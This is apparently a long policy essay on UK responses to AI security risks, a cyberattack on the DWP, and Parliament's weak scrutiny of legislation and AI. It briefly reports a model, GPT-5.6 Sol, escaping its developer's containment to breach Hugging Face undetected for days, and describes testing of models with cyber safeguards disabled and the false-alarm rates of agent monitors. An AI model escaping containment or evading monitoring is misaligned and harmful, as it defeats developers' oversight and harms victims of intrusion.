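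The rest of the package consisted mostly of measures the government intended to consider. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to consider stronger protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and to look at how companies might report near misses. The government also planned to explore technology for checking developers' claims about their systems. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that a major incident caused by AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed for, and officials were still working on a plan for one.

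Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro reported. This described the announcement accurately, but it is a weaker criticism of the work on government code, because ministers don't need a new power to repair their own systems. The AI clause that the government added to the bill a few days later partly addresses the lack of new powers, though its scope is still unclear.

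Polo's point about developers is the hardest to answer. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He concluded that expert institutions matter as well as laws. But the first four factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and mill owners could not refuse them entry, whereas the AI Security Institute still has to ask developers for access.

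### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays pensions and benefits to around 20 million people. Staff noticed unusual activity on Thursday 26 November, and the department had taken down all its online services by about nine that evening, according to a Times journalist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. The department told the public and the Information Commissioner on Friday. *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that by Saturday the department had established that someone had deliberately tried to break in.

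Shutting everything down protected the department's most important service. Regular payments continued, and the department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *DWP restores Universal Credit platform after cyber attack*. By early December the department had found no evidence that attackers had taken anyone's data, though it was still investigating.

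People who needed something other than a regular payment had a worse week. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had 8.4 million recipients in August, and none of them could use their online accounts until Wednesday 2 December. After that, new applicants still had to verify identity documents by telephone or at a Jobcentre instead of online. The Department for Work and Pensions promised in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* to backdate claims and not to penalise people for missing appointments because of the attack. But it kept its helplines to their usual hours, so they were closed over the first weekend. LBC reported in *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* that the online services for both came back about a week after the attack.

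Some large companies have taken much longer to recover. Marks & Spencer stopped selling online for about six weeks after an attack in 2025, and Jaguar Land Rover halted production for five, according to LBC's *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems*. Attackers may have got much further into those companies' systems than into the DWP's, so the department's quicker recovery may reflect luck as well as skill, though its early shutdown may also have stopped the attackers from getting further.

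Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, said that turning the systems off was the right decision. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio agreed in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, but called such shutdowns a "symptom of limited containment". A department that can isolate one infected part of its network can keep the rest running. Dearing thought public networks were so interconnected, and so full of old systems, that when staff don't know how far an attacker has got, their only safe option is to switch everything off. His industry has a commercial interest in this view because it sells tools for isolating parts of a network, but the DWP did have to close almost every public service it runs online.

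The claim that the attackers used AI is plausible but unproven. Burnham based it on the speed and nature of the activity, and the government has not named the tools or the people responsible. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warned readers not to mistake his assessment for a forensic finding. According to LBC, Burnham also told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may be because victims are getting better at recognising AI, but it is too large to dismiss.

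According to the NCSC, recent attacks of this kind exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the DWP attack was similar, routine maintenance would probably have done more to prevent it than any agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Old systems and missing specialists

Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause of the attack, an expert review at the DWP to find lessons for other departments, and the rapid check of every department's defences. 10 Downing Street also pointed to the £500 million in the Budget for AI testing and cyber defence, which adds to £200 million from the last Spending Review.

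The government had been warned about most of the likely findings. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that the cyber threat to government was severe and growing quickly, and that skills shortages were the biggest risk to building resilience. Two months later the Public Accounts Committee found that some of the riskiest old systems had no money for repairs. On 16 November, ten days before the attack, a Lords committee called the government's plans outdated and asked for a Cabinet minister for resilience.

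DSIT's main answer on skills was a government Cyber Profession, launched in February 2026 with an academy, apprenticeships, a recruitment hub and better terms for specialists. This is probably the right remedy, but DSIT did not say how many posts it would fill or by when. Training people will also take years, while a new frontier model appears every few weeks.

Old systems take even longer to fix. In December the NCSC advised taking them offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly. But a department that needs an old system to pay pensions has to replace it first, and until then can only limit what else the system connects to.

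The government has also demanded more of others than of itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose reporting deadlines and fines on private data centres, but its new rules do not cover government services. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether to include those services. A legal duty to report attacks and meet a published standard would be more useful than fines, because MPs and auditors could check whether departments complied. Fining a department would achieve little, since the money would only move from one part of government to another.

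Ministers can make all of these repairs without the consent of the US government or a company in San Francisco, because they own the systems. The hackathons showed that skilled people with time to look can find hundreds of flaws on a very small budget. The government can defend itself much better than it does now if prime ministers keep funding this work after news coverage fades.

### What ministers could ask of developers

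Money and maintenance would not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face, because the weaknesses were in OpenAI's containment and monitoring, which no British official had the right to inspect.

The DWP attack may eventually test the government's relations with developers too, depending on which model the attackers used. If it was a commercial model running on its developer's computers, the company may hold records of the attackers' requests and could close their accounts. If it was an open model running on the attackers' own machines, its developer could not have seen or stopped the attack. Investigators should try to establish which it was, because misuse of a commercial model would be an argument for requiring companies to detect and report such misuse, while misuse of an open model would mostly be an argument for better defences.

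In the Mythos case, government learned what it needed because Anthropic chose to share the model, and the public learned about the breach in July because Hugging Face chose to disclose it. Both companies behaved well, but ministers could not have compelled either decision. A Commons committee is now examining how developers test their models and report incidents. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced the inquiry two days after Narayan's speech.

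How well developers contain their models matters more with each new model. The AI Security Institute has since tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July breach, on its hardest simulated network, and it failed to break in every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the same network in every run they completed. The NCSC cautioned that these results do not prove the models could breach a real organisation with a good security team watching. But OpenAI took days to learn that the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped, and it found out from the victim.

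## Parliament's scrutiny of recent major policies, and the case that it is inadequate

Parliament would have to create any legal right to inspect AI developers, and MPs and peers would have to find the weaknesses in ministers' proposals. Many people who study Parliament think it scrutinises policies of every kind badly. Their criticism predates the debate about AI, and most of the evidence for it comes from other policy areas.

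### A bill's route through both Houses

Most major government bills start in the Commons. The first reading is a formality, and the second is a debate and vote on the bill's general purpose. *The Assisted Dying Bill*, an article by Fox and England of the Hansard Society, reports that the median gap between a bill's publication and that debate was 14 days in the parliament of 2019 to 2024. In 2025 MPs had 13 days to read the 317-page Crime and Policing Bill.

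After second reading, the Commons usually votes on a programme motion, which sets a timetable for the remaining stages. Ministers write it and their majority passes it. When the time for a stage runs out, debate stops, and MPs can pass clauses that nobody has discussed. Several witnesses quoted in the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* worried that these timetables leave the Commons too little time.

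In committee, MPs go through the bill clause by clause. Most bills go to a public bill committee, a small group set up only for that bill. In practice the party whips, who organise each party's votes, choose the committee's members, and a government with a majority in the Commons also has a majority on the committee. Whips have little reason to pick an MP who knows the subject well but might vote against the party. Some bills go to a committee of the whole House instead. Neither these bills nor those that start in the Lords have a formal stage for hearing from experts, as PSA Parliaments' *Parliamentary scrutiny* (2023) explains.

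At report stage any MP can propose changes, and ministers often do. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process* (2022) warned that governments were more often making substantial amendments at late stages. The Employment Rights Bill doubled to 300 pages as it went through the Commons, so MPs voted at second reading on about half of what they eventually passed.

The Lords has similar stages but no programme motions. Peers can debate every amendment, and the parties agree informally how far to get each day. This makes the Lords better suited to detailed work. But when ministers add something to a bill there, MPs first consider it when the bill returns to the Commons, after the detailed stages there are over.

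The two Houses then send amendments back and forth until they agree, a stage known as ping-pong. The Commons timetable is especially tight at this point. Once the allotted time is over, MPs can usually vote on a further amendment only if a minister has moved it, according to *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (England and Fox, 2026).

The end of a parliamentary session adds to the hurry, because unfinished bills normally fall. *What is Before Parliament?* (Ghazi, 2026) explains that ministers can carry a government bill over to the next session only if it is still in the House where it started. In spring 2026, the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters podcast e138* estimated that ministers might have just 12 sitting days after Easter to finish their remaining bills.

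All of this assumes that the policy is in the bill. A skeleton bill contains little more than a framework and leaves the substance to regulations that ministers write later. Some bills also include "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change Acts of Parliament by regulation. The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2018) treated both as problems in its report on delegated powers.

### Regulations that Parliament cannot amend

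The government does not have to find time for a vote on rejecting regulations, so many objections never reach a debate. In the first months after the 2015 election, MPs and peers submitted 12 motions to reject regulations and debated only four, according to the Hansard Society.

Parliament sometimes debates regulations too late for the debate to matter. The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* describes three Commons debates held after the 40-day limit for objections had passed. MPs could still vote against the regulations, but the law no longer obliged the government to withdraw them. More recently, new rules restricting prisoners' social visits came into force on 2 September 2026, and the Lords debated them on 3 November. Unlock, a charity for people with criminal records, complained about this in *Government bypass Parliament to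 restrict prison visits* (2026).

Ministers can also make some important changes without any scrutiny. The Hansard Society's *Prisoner release* criticises the government for using commencement regulations, which normally just bring an Act into force, to exclude people convicted of certain offences from an early release scheme that Parliament had approved. The Home Secretary can change how the immigration rules apply without telling Parliament, according to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report*.

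Mitchell's *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites a 2016 lecture in which Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that Parliament had rejected outright 17 of about 170,000 pieces of delegated legislation since 1950, or 0.01 per cent. Counting only those that come before Parliament, the rate is still roughly one in 4,000.

A low rejection rate does not prove that scrutiny is poor. Most regulations are technical, and few people would want Parliament to reject a tenth of them. Ministers also withdraw some instruments, perhaps because they expect opposition. They withdrew 15 in the same months of 2015, though some of those may have contained mistakes. Peers know they are unelected and use their veto sparingly. In February 2026 they voted by 295 to 62 against rejecting new public order regulations, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

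The rule against amending regulations probably does more harm than the low rate of rejection. An MP who likes most of a set of regulations can only accept or reject the whole, and will nearly always accept it. Ministers know this when they draft regulations, so they can include provisions that MPs dislike.

### The critique at its strongest

The critics' best argument is that each of these weaknesses makes the others worse. *The Slow Death of Parliamentary Scrutiny*, a 2023 article by Alice Lilly, then at the Institute for Government, begins with the Commons' lack of time. Only 27 per cent of bills in the previous five sessions had gone to a committee that heard oral evidence. The Commons gave the Illegal Migration Bill of 2023 at most 12 hours in committee and passed it before its impact assessment was due. Tim Loughton, a Conservative MP who had tabled several amendments to the bill, got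 a few minutes to speak to them.

Hannah White of the Institute for Government thought the timetable for that bill showed how far expectations of scrutiny had fallen in a decade. Governments have always hurried in emergencies, but Lilly quotes Ruth Fox's view that ministers then got used to the speed and kept it up for non-emergency bills.

The Lords tries to scrutinise the bills that the Commons has no time for. In the first four months of 2023 it sat past ten at night 16 times, about once every four sitting days. But peers can do little with a bill that has no substance yet. Fox told Lilly that ministers were legislating before they had settled the policy, then adding dozens of amendments as they worked it out.

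Two Lords committees made the same complaint in 2021, in reports titled *Government by Diktat* and *Democracy Denied*. Lord Blencathra, who chaired one of them, said that bills were "far too often" skeletal and that the regulations that filled them in might get "little or no scrutiny at all". The government answered in 2022 that some bills need wide powers and that Parliament is free to refuse them. Parliament can refuse in theory, but in practice refusal depends mostly on the government's own MPs, who work to a timetable the government sets.

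MPs also gain very little from this work. Voters notice help with a benefits claim much more than a well-drafted amendment, and Lilly reports that constituency casework rose sharply in the pandemic and stayed high. Lord Norton, a peer who studies Parliament, asked, "Who watches a public bill committee?" MPs gain even less from scrutinising regulations. The Hansard Society (2021) quotes the Labour MP Angela Eagle, who said it was "pretty bloody boring" to sit on a committee considering them when you could be on a television quiz show.

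Poor scrutiny also lets mistakes into the law. In one week of February 2023, a Lords committee found errors in 35 per cent of the instruments it examined, though that week may have been unrepresentative. Departments, not MPs, made the errors, but departments would probably check their regulations more carefully if they expected someone to read them closely. The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) concluded that the whole system was "no longer fit for purpose".

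### Pandemic regulations

The pandemic is the critics' strongest example, though ministers also had their best excuse then. The Coronavirus Act 2020 passed within five sitting days. Ministers made most of the lockdown rules under a much older public health Act, which let them put urgent rules into force at once and ask for Parliament's approval up to 28 days later. MPs could therefore be debating restrictions that had been in force for weeks and that ministers had sometimes already replaced.

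By autumn 2020, when the Hansard Society published *Building on the 'Brady amendment'*, the government had laid 247 statutory instruments on Covid-19. Of these, 178 were already in force, or soon would be, without needing a vote. Any debates lasted three hours at most, even though the rules determined whether people could leave home or open their shops.

Steve Baker, a Conservative MP who opposed many of the restrictions, called the scrutiny "a farce" in *Democratic control of political power matters*. He said that even the most experienced members could not work out what they were debating or which rules were in force. The rules were changing so fast that lawyers and the police struggled with them too, which suggests that the members' confusion was not simply a failure of competence.

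It took MPs six months to push back. In September 2020 Graham Brady, a senior Conservative backbencher, backed an amendment demanding that MPs vote on measures in advance. The amendment never came to a vote, but it had enough support that ministers, facing possible defeat, promised advance votes on significant national measures where possible.

The speed was reasonable in March 2020, when a week's delay could have led to many deaths. It became harder to defend over the following months, because ministers could foresee many of the later decisions and could have let Parliament examine the rules first.

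### The Online Safety Act

Parliament considered the Online Safety Act 2023 at length. Ministers published a draft in May 2021, and a joint committee of MPs and peers spent months examining it before ministers introduced the bill in March 2022. They later dropped its most disputed duties, on content that was legal but harmful to adults, and sent part of the bill back to committee. It became law in October 2023, under the third prime minister to deal with it.

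Backbenchers also changed the bill. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs supported an amendment that would let courts jail technology executives who failed to protect children. Ministers had resisted it, but agreed to write their own version rather than risk defeat.

Despite all this scrutiny, the Act left a large gap because it covers only some chatbots. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, while the bill was before Parliament and eleven months before it passed. Fox and England cite the bill as proof that examining a draft first does not solve every problem. It would be harsh to blame MPs and peers for failing to predict how people would use a product that had just launched, but they had most of a year to consider it before the Act passed.

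Ministers tried to close the gap in early 2026 with the broad power over chatbots that Baroness Kidron opposed. They added it to the Crime and Policing Bill at report stage in the Lords, after the bill had finished its main stages in the Commons. The Hansard Society's researchers thought the wording went much further than applying existing duties to chatbots, and could allow new criminal offences or fees. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the government, asked how Parliament could make an informed choice "at break-neck speed".

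### The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill

The schools bill had two full days at report stage in the Commons, more than almost any other government bill that session, but problems arose with changes made late in its passage. On 21 January 2026 peers added a requirement to keep under-16s off social media. Ministers were still consulting on the idea, so they asked MPs to replace the requirement with a broad ministerial power.

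Under that power, ministers would choose the age limit, the services covered, the kind of restriction and the means of enforcement. The power could apply to almost any internet service, including a chatbot or a private network that hides a user's location. The government's own guidance for departments says a lack of time to develop a policy is unlikely to justify a delegated power.

Ministers argued that they needed the power to act "within months, not years". England and Fox replied that a short bill on one subject can pass in weeks, or even days. The suggestion of days is a little awkward, since critics also complain about bills being passed that quickly, but MPs could at least have amended a short bill.

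MPs first saw the new power during ping-pong, the stage when a bill passes between the two Houses until they agree. A Liberal Democrat MP complained in a column for Ivybridge Today that the government had allowed "a fraction of the time needed" and had whipped its members to vote down many of the Lords' amendments. On 27 April, each House formally insisted on its position and sent the bill back, according to the papers listed in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026). In Hansard's *Commons Reasons and Amendments* (2026), the minister in the Lords calls the exchanges "rather fast-paced". Peers gave way on 28 April, defeating a rival motion by 181 votes to 91 and accepting the government's, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Commons rejected Lords amendment requiring mandatory social media access restrictions* (2026).

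The peers still won a firmer commitment from the government. Ministers had first asked for a power they could choose never to use, but the final Act requires a progress report within three months and regulations within a year after that, according to Digital Watch's *UK House of Commons backs amendments in lieu on Children’s Wellbeing Bill*. Laura Trott, who spoke for the Conservatives, called it "a huge step forward" but complained about the delay. Earlier in April, the government had also accepted Lords amendments that strengthen the right of children in care to see their siblings and require schools to have an allergy policy, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) reports.

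So Parliament had much more effect on whether ministers would act than on what they would do. *Doubts still linger over UK bill that sets social media curbs* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the Act commits ministers to "some form" of restriction and leaves important details open. Members will see those details in regulations they can't amend.

### The assisted dying bill, a case against the critique

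The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let some adults with less than six months to live get medical help to die. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, introduced it in October 2024 as a private member's bill. It got far more time than most government bills, though opponents often said she was rushing it.

| Bill | Days from publication to second reading | Committee stage in the Commons |
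|---|---|---|
| Illegal Migration Bill (2023) | 6 | 2 days, 12 hours at most |
| Crime and Policing Bill (2025) | 13 | 13 sittings |
| Terminally Ill Adults Bill (2024–25) | 18 | 29 sittings, 88 hours |

The committee heard 50 witnesses, more than any bill committee since the Commons introduced oral evidence in 2006. It also agreed to 41 amendments from MPs other than Leadbeater, 32 of them from MPs who had voted against the bill at second reading. Almost all amendments to government bills fail if ministers don't support them.

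The scrutiny had faults too. The choice of witnesses favoured supporters of the bill. Leadbeater had only 85 days to work out the policy before the first debate, without the support of a government department, and the bill gave ministers 34 powers to fill in the details. Months in committee could not fully make up for the lack of preparation.

The bill then went to the Lords, where the problem was slow progress. Peers tabled about 1,200 amendments, the most for any bill since 2006. That was about 23 per page, while no other bill of similar or greater length that session had more than six per page. In January 2026 the Hansard Society's *Assisted dying bill* (2026) calculated that peers were taking an hour and 51 minutes over each group of amendments. At that rate they needed 16 more long sittings to finish the committee stage alone, but the government had granted seven in total.

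Lord Falconer, who sponsored the assisted dying bill in the Lords, told Pulse that peers had completed seven of its 59 clauses after 13 days in committee. The bill ran out of time in April 2026. By then the Lords had agreed to three amendments, according to *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2026).

Mark D'Arcy, who presents the Hansard Society's podcast with Fox, called this a filibuster, but opponents of the bill disagreed. O'Grady's *Will the assisted dying bill ever make it onto the statute book?* reports that Nikki da Costa, an expert on parliamentary procedure, argued that the bill was dangerous for vulnerable people and that Falconer wanted peers to wave it through. The Bishop of Newcastle called close scrutiny a "moral necessity", according to Church Times' *Assisted-dying Bill falls in House of Lords* (2026). Many peers surely had sincere objections, but their approach was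 a strange way to make the bill safer, because the Lords usually votes on amendments at report stage, which the bill never reached.

In June MPs debated a petition with 114,000 signatures. Its supporters argued that the Lords should be able to scrutinise bills but not block them (Westminster Brief's transcript, Westminster Brief's *Progression of Bills through Parliament*). By then Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, was bringing back the assisted dying bill. A second Commons vote for an identical bill could have let it become law without the Lords' consent (the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*).

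MPs passed the assisted dying bill by 314 votes to 291 in June 2025, but rejected it by 286 to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*. Some MPs probably changed sides, but overall the bill lost because votes in favour fell by 44, while votes against fell by only five.

Parliament's handling of the assisted dying bill is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can't examine a major policy. MPs heard a great deal of evidence, changed the text and reconsidered their decision after almost two years of argument. They had a free vote throughout, which means the whips did not tell them how to vote.

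### Digital identity

Parliament had the least influence over the digital identity scheme. When Starmer announced it in September 2025, he said people would need it to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it on Parliament's website. Starmer later gave up on making it compulsory, and Burnham scrapped the rest in his first week as prime minister.

Darren Jones, a former minister, revealed only then that nobody had ever costed the scheme, Ball reports. It came up because Burnham wanted to use the money set aside for the scheme to help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills. The scheme had been government policy for about ten months, and its cost was one of the most obvious things for MPs to ask about.

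Critics can fairly say that Parliament failed to expose this in time. Ministers can reply that it was still early and that Parliament would have seen a proper estimate before any major spending. But when ministers announce a scheme without a bill, it largely bypasses the stages where MPs could insist on an estimate. MPs can still ask questions and hold inquiries, but a minister without a figure can keep saying that the details will follow.

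The public and a change of leader did more to stop the identity scheme than any parliamentary procedure. Burnham had opposed compulsory identity cards before he took office. If Starmer had stayed, the weaker scheme would probably have continued.

### What Parliament's defenders say

The best-known reply to the critics is *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), by the political scientists Meg Russell and Daniel Gover. They followed 12 government bills and more than 4,000 proposed amendments, and interviewed over a hundred people who had been involved. Nearly all the amendments that passed were the government's own, but Russell and Gover found that many of these responded to earlier proposals by MPs or peers. This suggests Parliament had more influence on the bills than the government's share of successful amendments implies.

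They also found influence that doesn't appear in the voting record. Ministers and officials tried to guess what backbenchers and peers would reject, and left it out of the bill. A government may therefore go undefeated because it has learned what it can't get through Parliament.

The Online Safety Act fits this account well, since the clause on executives passed as the government's own text. The promise Brady won without a vote fits too. The Lords' record also supports the account. Peers delayed cuts to tax credits in October 2015, and the chancellor abandoned them the next month. Ten years later, peers turned the schools bill's optional power into a duty.

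Russell and Gover studied bills from before Brexit and the pandemic, though, and critics say those events made ministers want more delegated powers. Behind-the-scenes influence also works best when there is a definite proposal to change. If a bill only gives ministers the power to restrict some internet services for some children, a backbencher has little to bargain over. A government that avoids fights with its own MPs may still make technical mistakes that none of them notice.

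Another reply is that much of the criticism is fair but aimed at the wrong people. Governments decide when to introduce a bill, how finished it is and how long MPs get to discuss it. In September 2026, only 17 of the 172 bills before Parliament were the government's, but Ghazi thought those 17 were the most significant because the government controls the agenda. Backbenchers cannot normally propose a timetable even for their own bills.

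This is mostly right, but it understates MPs' responsibility, because a programme motion, which sets a bill's timetable, needs their votes. In October 2019 they rejected, by 322 to 308, a three-day timetable for the main Brexit bill. After an election gave Boris Johnson a large majority, a revised version passed in under a month. The Commons could have insisted on more time in both cases, but did so only when the government had no majority.

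### Competence, time, incentives and party control

The assisted dying bill is the closest thing to an experiment on whether MPs examine government bills so lightly because they lack ability. The same MPs held 29 committee sittings on it, compared with 13 on the much longer Crime and Policing Bill. They had no more training than before and almost no extra research staff, but they had time, their constituents cared about the result, and the whips left them free to decide. The comparison is imperfect because most people can form a view on assisted dying without studying it first. Still, it suggests that lack of ability is not the main reason.

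Party control looks like the biggest fault. It explains why government MPs vote for tight timetables, why committees reject sensible amendments from the opposition, and why ministers can add a sweeping power at the last moment with little fear of defeat. Some of this is acceptable for the sake of stable government, since voters elect a party partly to carry out its programme. But whips can get a bill passed without stopping a committee from hearing witnesses.

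The shortage of time mostly results from party control, but there can be other reasons to limit debate. The early pandemic was urgent. Without limits, a determined minority can also prevent a decision, as one did with the assisted dying bill in the Lords, which has no timetables. Critics of programme motions, which timetable bills in the Commons, seldom explain how they would stop a minority from doing the same there.

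Even if the whips relaxed party discipline, MPs would still have little incentive to scrutinise policy closely. An MP with a narrow majority and a lot of casework has strong reason to skip a debate on regulations that nobody will report and that MPs cannot change. Poor incentives probably weakened scrutiny of digital identity too, since attacking the scheme won attention while pressing for a costing was duller work.

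Incompetence is a real but narrower problem. Many of the MPs the Hansard Society interviewed about regulations didn't know how the procedures worked. Meg Hillier, an experienced Labour MP, told Lilly that new members get little real training. MPs have only a handful of staff to help them draft amendments or develop policy, and peers have fewer, according to the Institute for Government. Some of the worst incompetence is in departments, which produce the faulty regulations and unfinished bills.

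These faults need different remedies. Training and more research staff would be cheap, and would help most on technical subjects, where a member can't rely on experience or conscience. The Hansard Society proposes that a committee pick out the important regulations for closer examination, and that MPs be able to approve them on condition that ministers make specified changes. Ministers could still act quickly and use their majority to win the final vote, but they would have to explain themselves first. Lilly found it hard to imagine any government willingly agreeing to changes that would subject it to real scrutiny.

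## What MPs and peers know about AI, and how they have scrutinised it

Most MPs would have much less relevant knowledge for judging a bill on frontier AI than they had for assisted dying, because few of them have any training in AI. Their record on AI so far includes a long dispute over copyright, some short debates on safety, and a bill that a campaign group wrote.

### Overseeing what one does not understand

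An October article in Prospect (2026) argued that legislators are not equipped to oversee AI. Its first examples come from the US Congress, where a senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money without charging users, and a representative asked the head of Google about a problem with an iPhone, which Apple makes. The article rates British politicians little better. It says few MPs understood the financial derivatives that helped cause the 2008 crash. When Edward Snowden leaked details of mass surveillance in 2013, it turned out that most MPs had no real idea what the intelligence agencies could learn from records of people's communications. The article also cites Philip Hammond, then a senior minister, who struggled to explain how warrants for bulk interception worked.

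In both cases nearly all the knowledge was inside the organisations that Parliament was supposed to oversee. The article argues that AI is worse because even the insiders don't fully understand it, and quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying so in 2025.

The two parallels support slightly different conclusions. Regulators and the banks' own boards also failed to understand derivatives, so MPs would have had to know more than people whose job was to understand them. With surveillance, secrecy as well as ignorance limited scrutiny. Even a member with a doctorate in computer science could not have questioned a programme that nobody had told Parliament about. AI companies also keep a great deal private, so a legal duty to disclose what they know might help Parliament as much as a dozen new MPs with science degrees.

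The article uses ChatGPT to estimate how many of the 650 MPs could question an AI company. ChatGPT named one, Allison Gardner, who has a PhD in computational biology. For the Lords, the article mentions Lionel Tarassenko, who has worked on practical uses of machine learning. A chatbot is a poor way to make this count because its answer depends on which biographies it draws on and what it treats as expertise, and the article gives no criteria.

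MPs' own accounts of their careers suggest the count is too low, at least by a looser standard. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, is an engineer who used to work for Ofcom. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, is also an engineer. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, told the Commons that he learned about neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, at university "many years ago".

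None of this would enable them to argue with Anthropic's researchers about how to train a model. Perhaps one MP could meet that standard, but several more clearly have enough technical background to follow an expert's explanation and notice a gap in it. A count of science degrees would exclude Kanishka Narayan, the minister whom Burnham credits with teaching the Cabinet about AI.

The usual reply to the Prospect argument is that legislators need good advice and good questions, not doctorates. Parliament has passed laws on medicines and nuclear power with few pharmacologists or physicists among its members. Prospect accepts part of this. It discusses a 1985 book in which the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that a small group of experts should not control nuclear weapons, partly because expertise does not qualify anyone to make moral or political judgements. Similarly, a scientist can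 estimate how much an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, but people whom voters can remove should decide how much of that risk to accept in return for faster medical research.

Some of the best questions about AI in Parliament have come from members with no technical background. Baroness Chakrabarti, a lawyer, asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release, and the minister's answer showed how few could. In a Lords exchange on Westminster Brief, a peer recalled that in 1982 the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to develop an ethical framework for human embryology, long before many of the techniques were possible. The peer wanted a similar commission on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, and worried that nobody was studying what AI should do while the AI Security Institute studied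 what it does.

A follow-up question is harder to ask than an opening one. If a minister says that the institute has tested more than 30 models, a member has to know a little about testing to ask how many of those tests came before release and how much the company let the testers see. A member who has an adviser can get such questions in advance, but can only ask them if the format allows a follow-up.

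### What surveys and tests have measured

The best-known survey of MPs' understanding of AI is more than three years old. YouGov questioned 108 MPs online in May 2023 for Appraise, a group that studies public attitudes to AI. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society.

With a sample that size, the true figure for understanding could easily have been between about 16 and 30 per cent, even if the MPs who answered were typical. The survey is also out of date, because about half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new. ChatGPT had been available for only six months at the time of the survey, and most MPs have presumably used something like it since.

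Self-assessment is a weak measure of knowledge. An MP who has read one newspaper article may feel better informed than one who has spent a year on a select committee and learned how much is uncertain. Many researchers would hesitate to claim they understand what AI means for society. The survey is better evidence of how confident MPs felt, which still matters because a member who feels out of their depth is less likely to challenge a minister.

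The Royal Statistical Society has given MPs a narrower but more objective test. In 2011 it asked 97 MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses, and 40 per cent correctly said one in four. About ten years later it asked 101 MPs the same question, and 52 per cent got it right. The improvement is encouraging, but with samples this small it could just about be chance.

The later test also asked MPs how likely it was that someone who tested positive for a virus had it, if the medical test wrongly gives a positive result to one healthy person in 1,000. About one MP in six gave the right answer, which is that nobody can tell without knowing how common the virus is.

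The same reasoning applies to the software that companies use to watch AI agents for dangerous behaviour. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches every one of these but also flags one harmless action in 1,000. It will raise about 11 alarms in 10,000 actions, ten of them false. An MP who doesn't understand this could accept a company's claim that its monitor is "99.9 per cent accurate" without asking whether the staff who receive the alarms still take them seriously.

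But the Society gave MPs no warning of these questions and no help with them. Their answers show what members can do alone, and members rarely have to work alone if they use the advice available to them.

### Librarians, committee staff and campaigners

Parliament employs people to supply knowledge that its members lack. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology serves both Houses and publishes short briefings on scientific subjects after outside experts have reviewed them. The Commons and Lords libraries also produce briefings and answer members' questions in confidence. Select committees have small permanent staffs, some with specialist training, and can appoint outside advisers for an inquiry.

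These services are impartial, so they are good at establishing facts. In a debate on AI safety in December 2025, Mohamed cited a Commons Library briefing which found that data centres used 2.5 per cent of Britain's electricity and that their consumption would probably rise fourfold by 2030. But because the services are impartial, they will not tell an MP whether to ban superintelligence, or draft a bill to do it.

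The Lords also gets expertise from its members' other work. Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister under Rishi Sunak, has since called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, opened a short debate in June 2026 on the case for an AI law covering all sectors. He began by declaring paid or advisory interests, including with an IT company and a law firm (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such outside work keeps peers up to date, but it can also give them clients with an interest in what the law says.

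Campaign groups give MPs and peers support that impartial staff do not. ControlAI, whose backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is the most active on superintelligence. More than 100 MPs and peers had supported its call for binding regulation by December 2025, and more than 125 by July 2026. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, thanked the group for its support when he opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Mohamed thanked two people from another group, PauseAI, for helping him prepare for the December debate.

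ControlAI has also supplied wording for legislation. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that Alex Sobel's proposed change to the cyber security bill defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, used the same words in comments published by California Insider.

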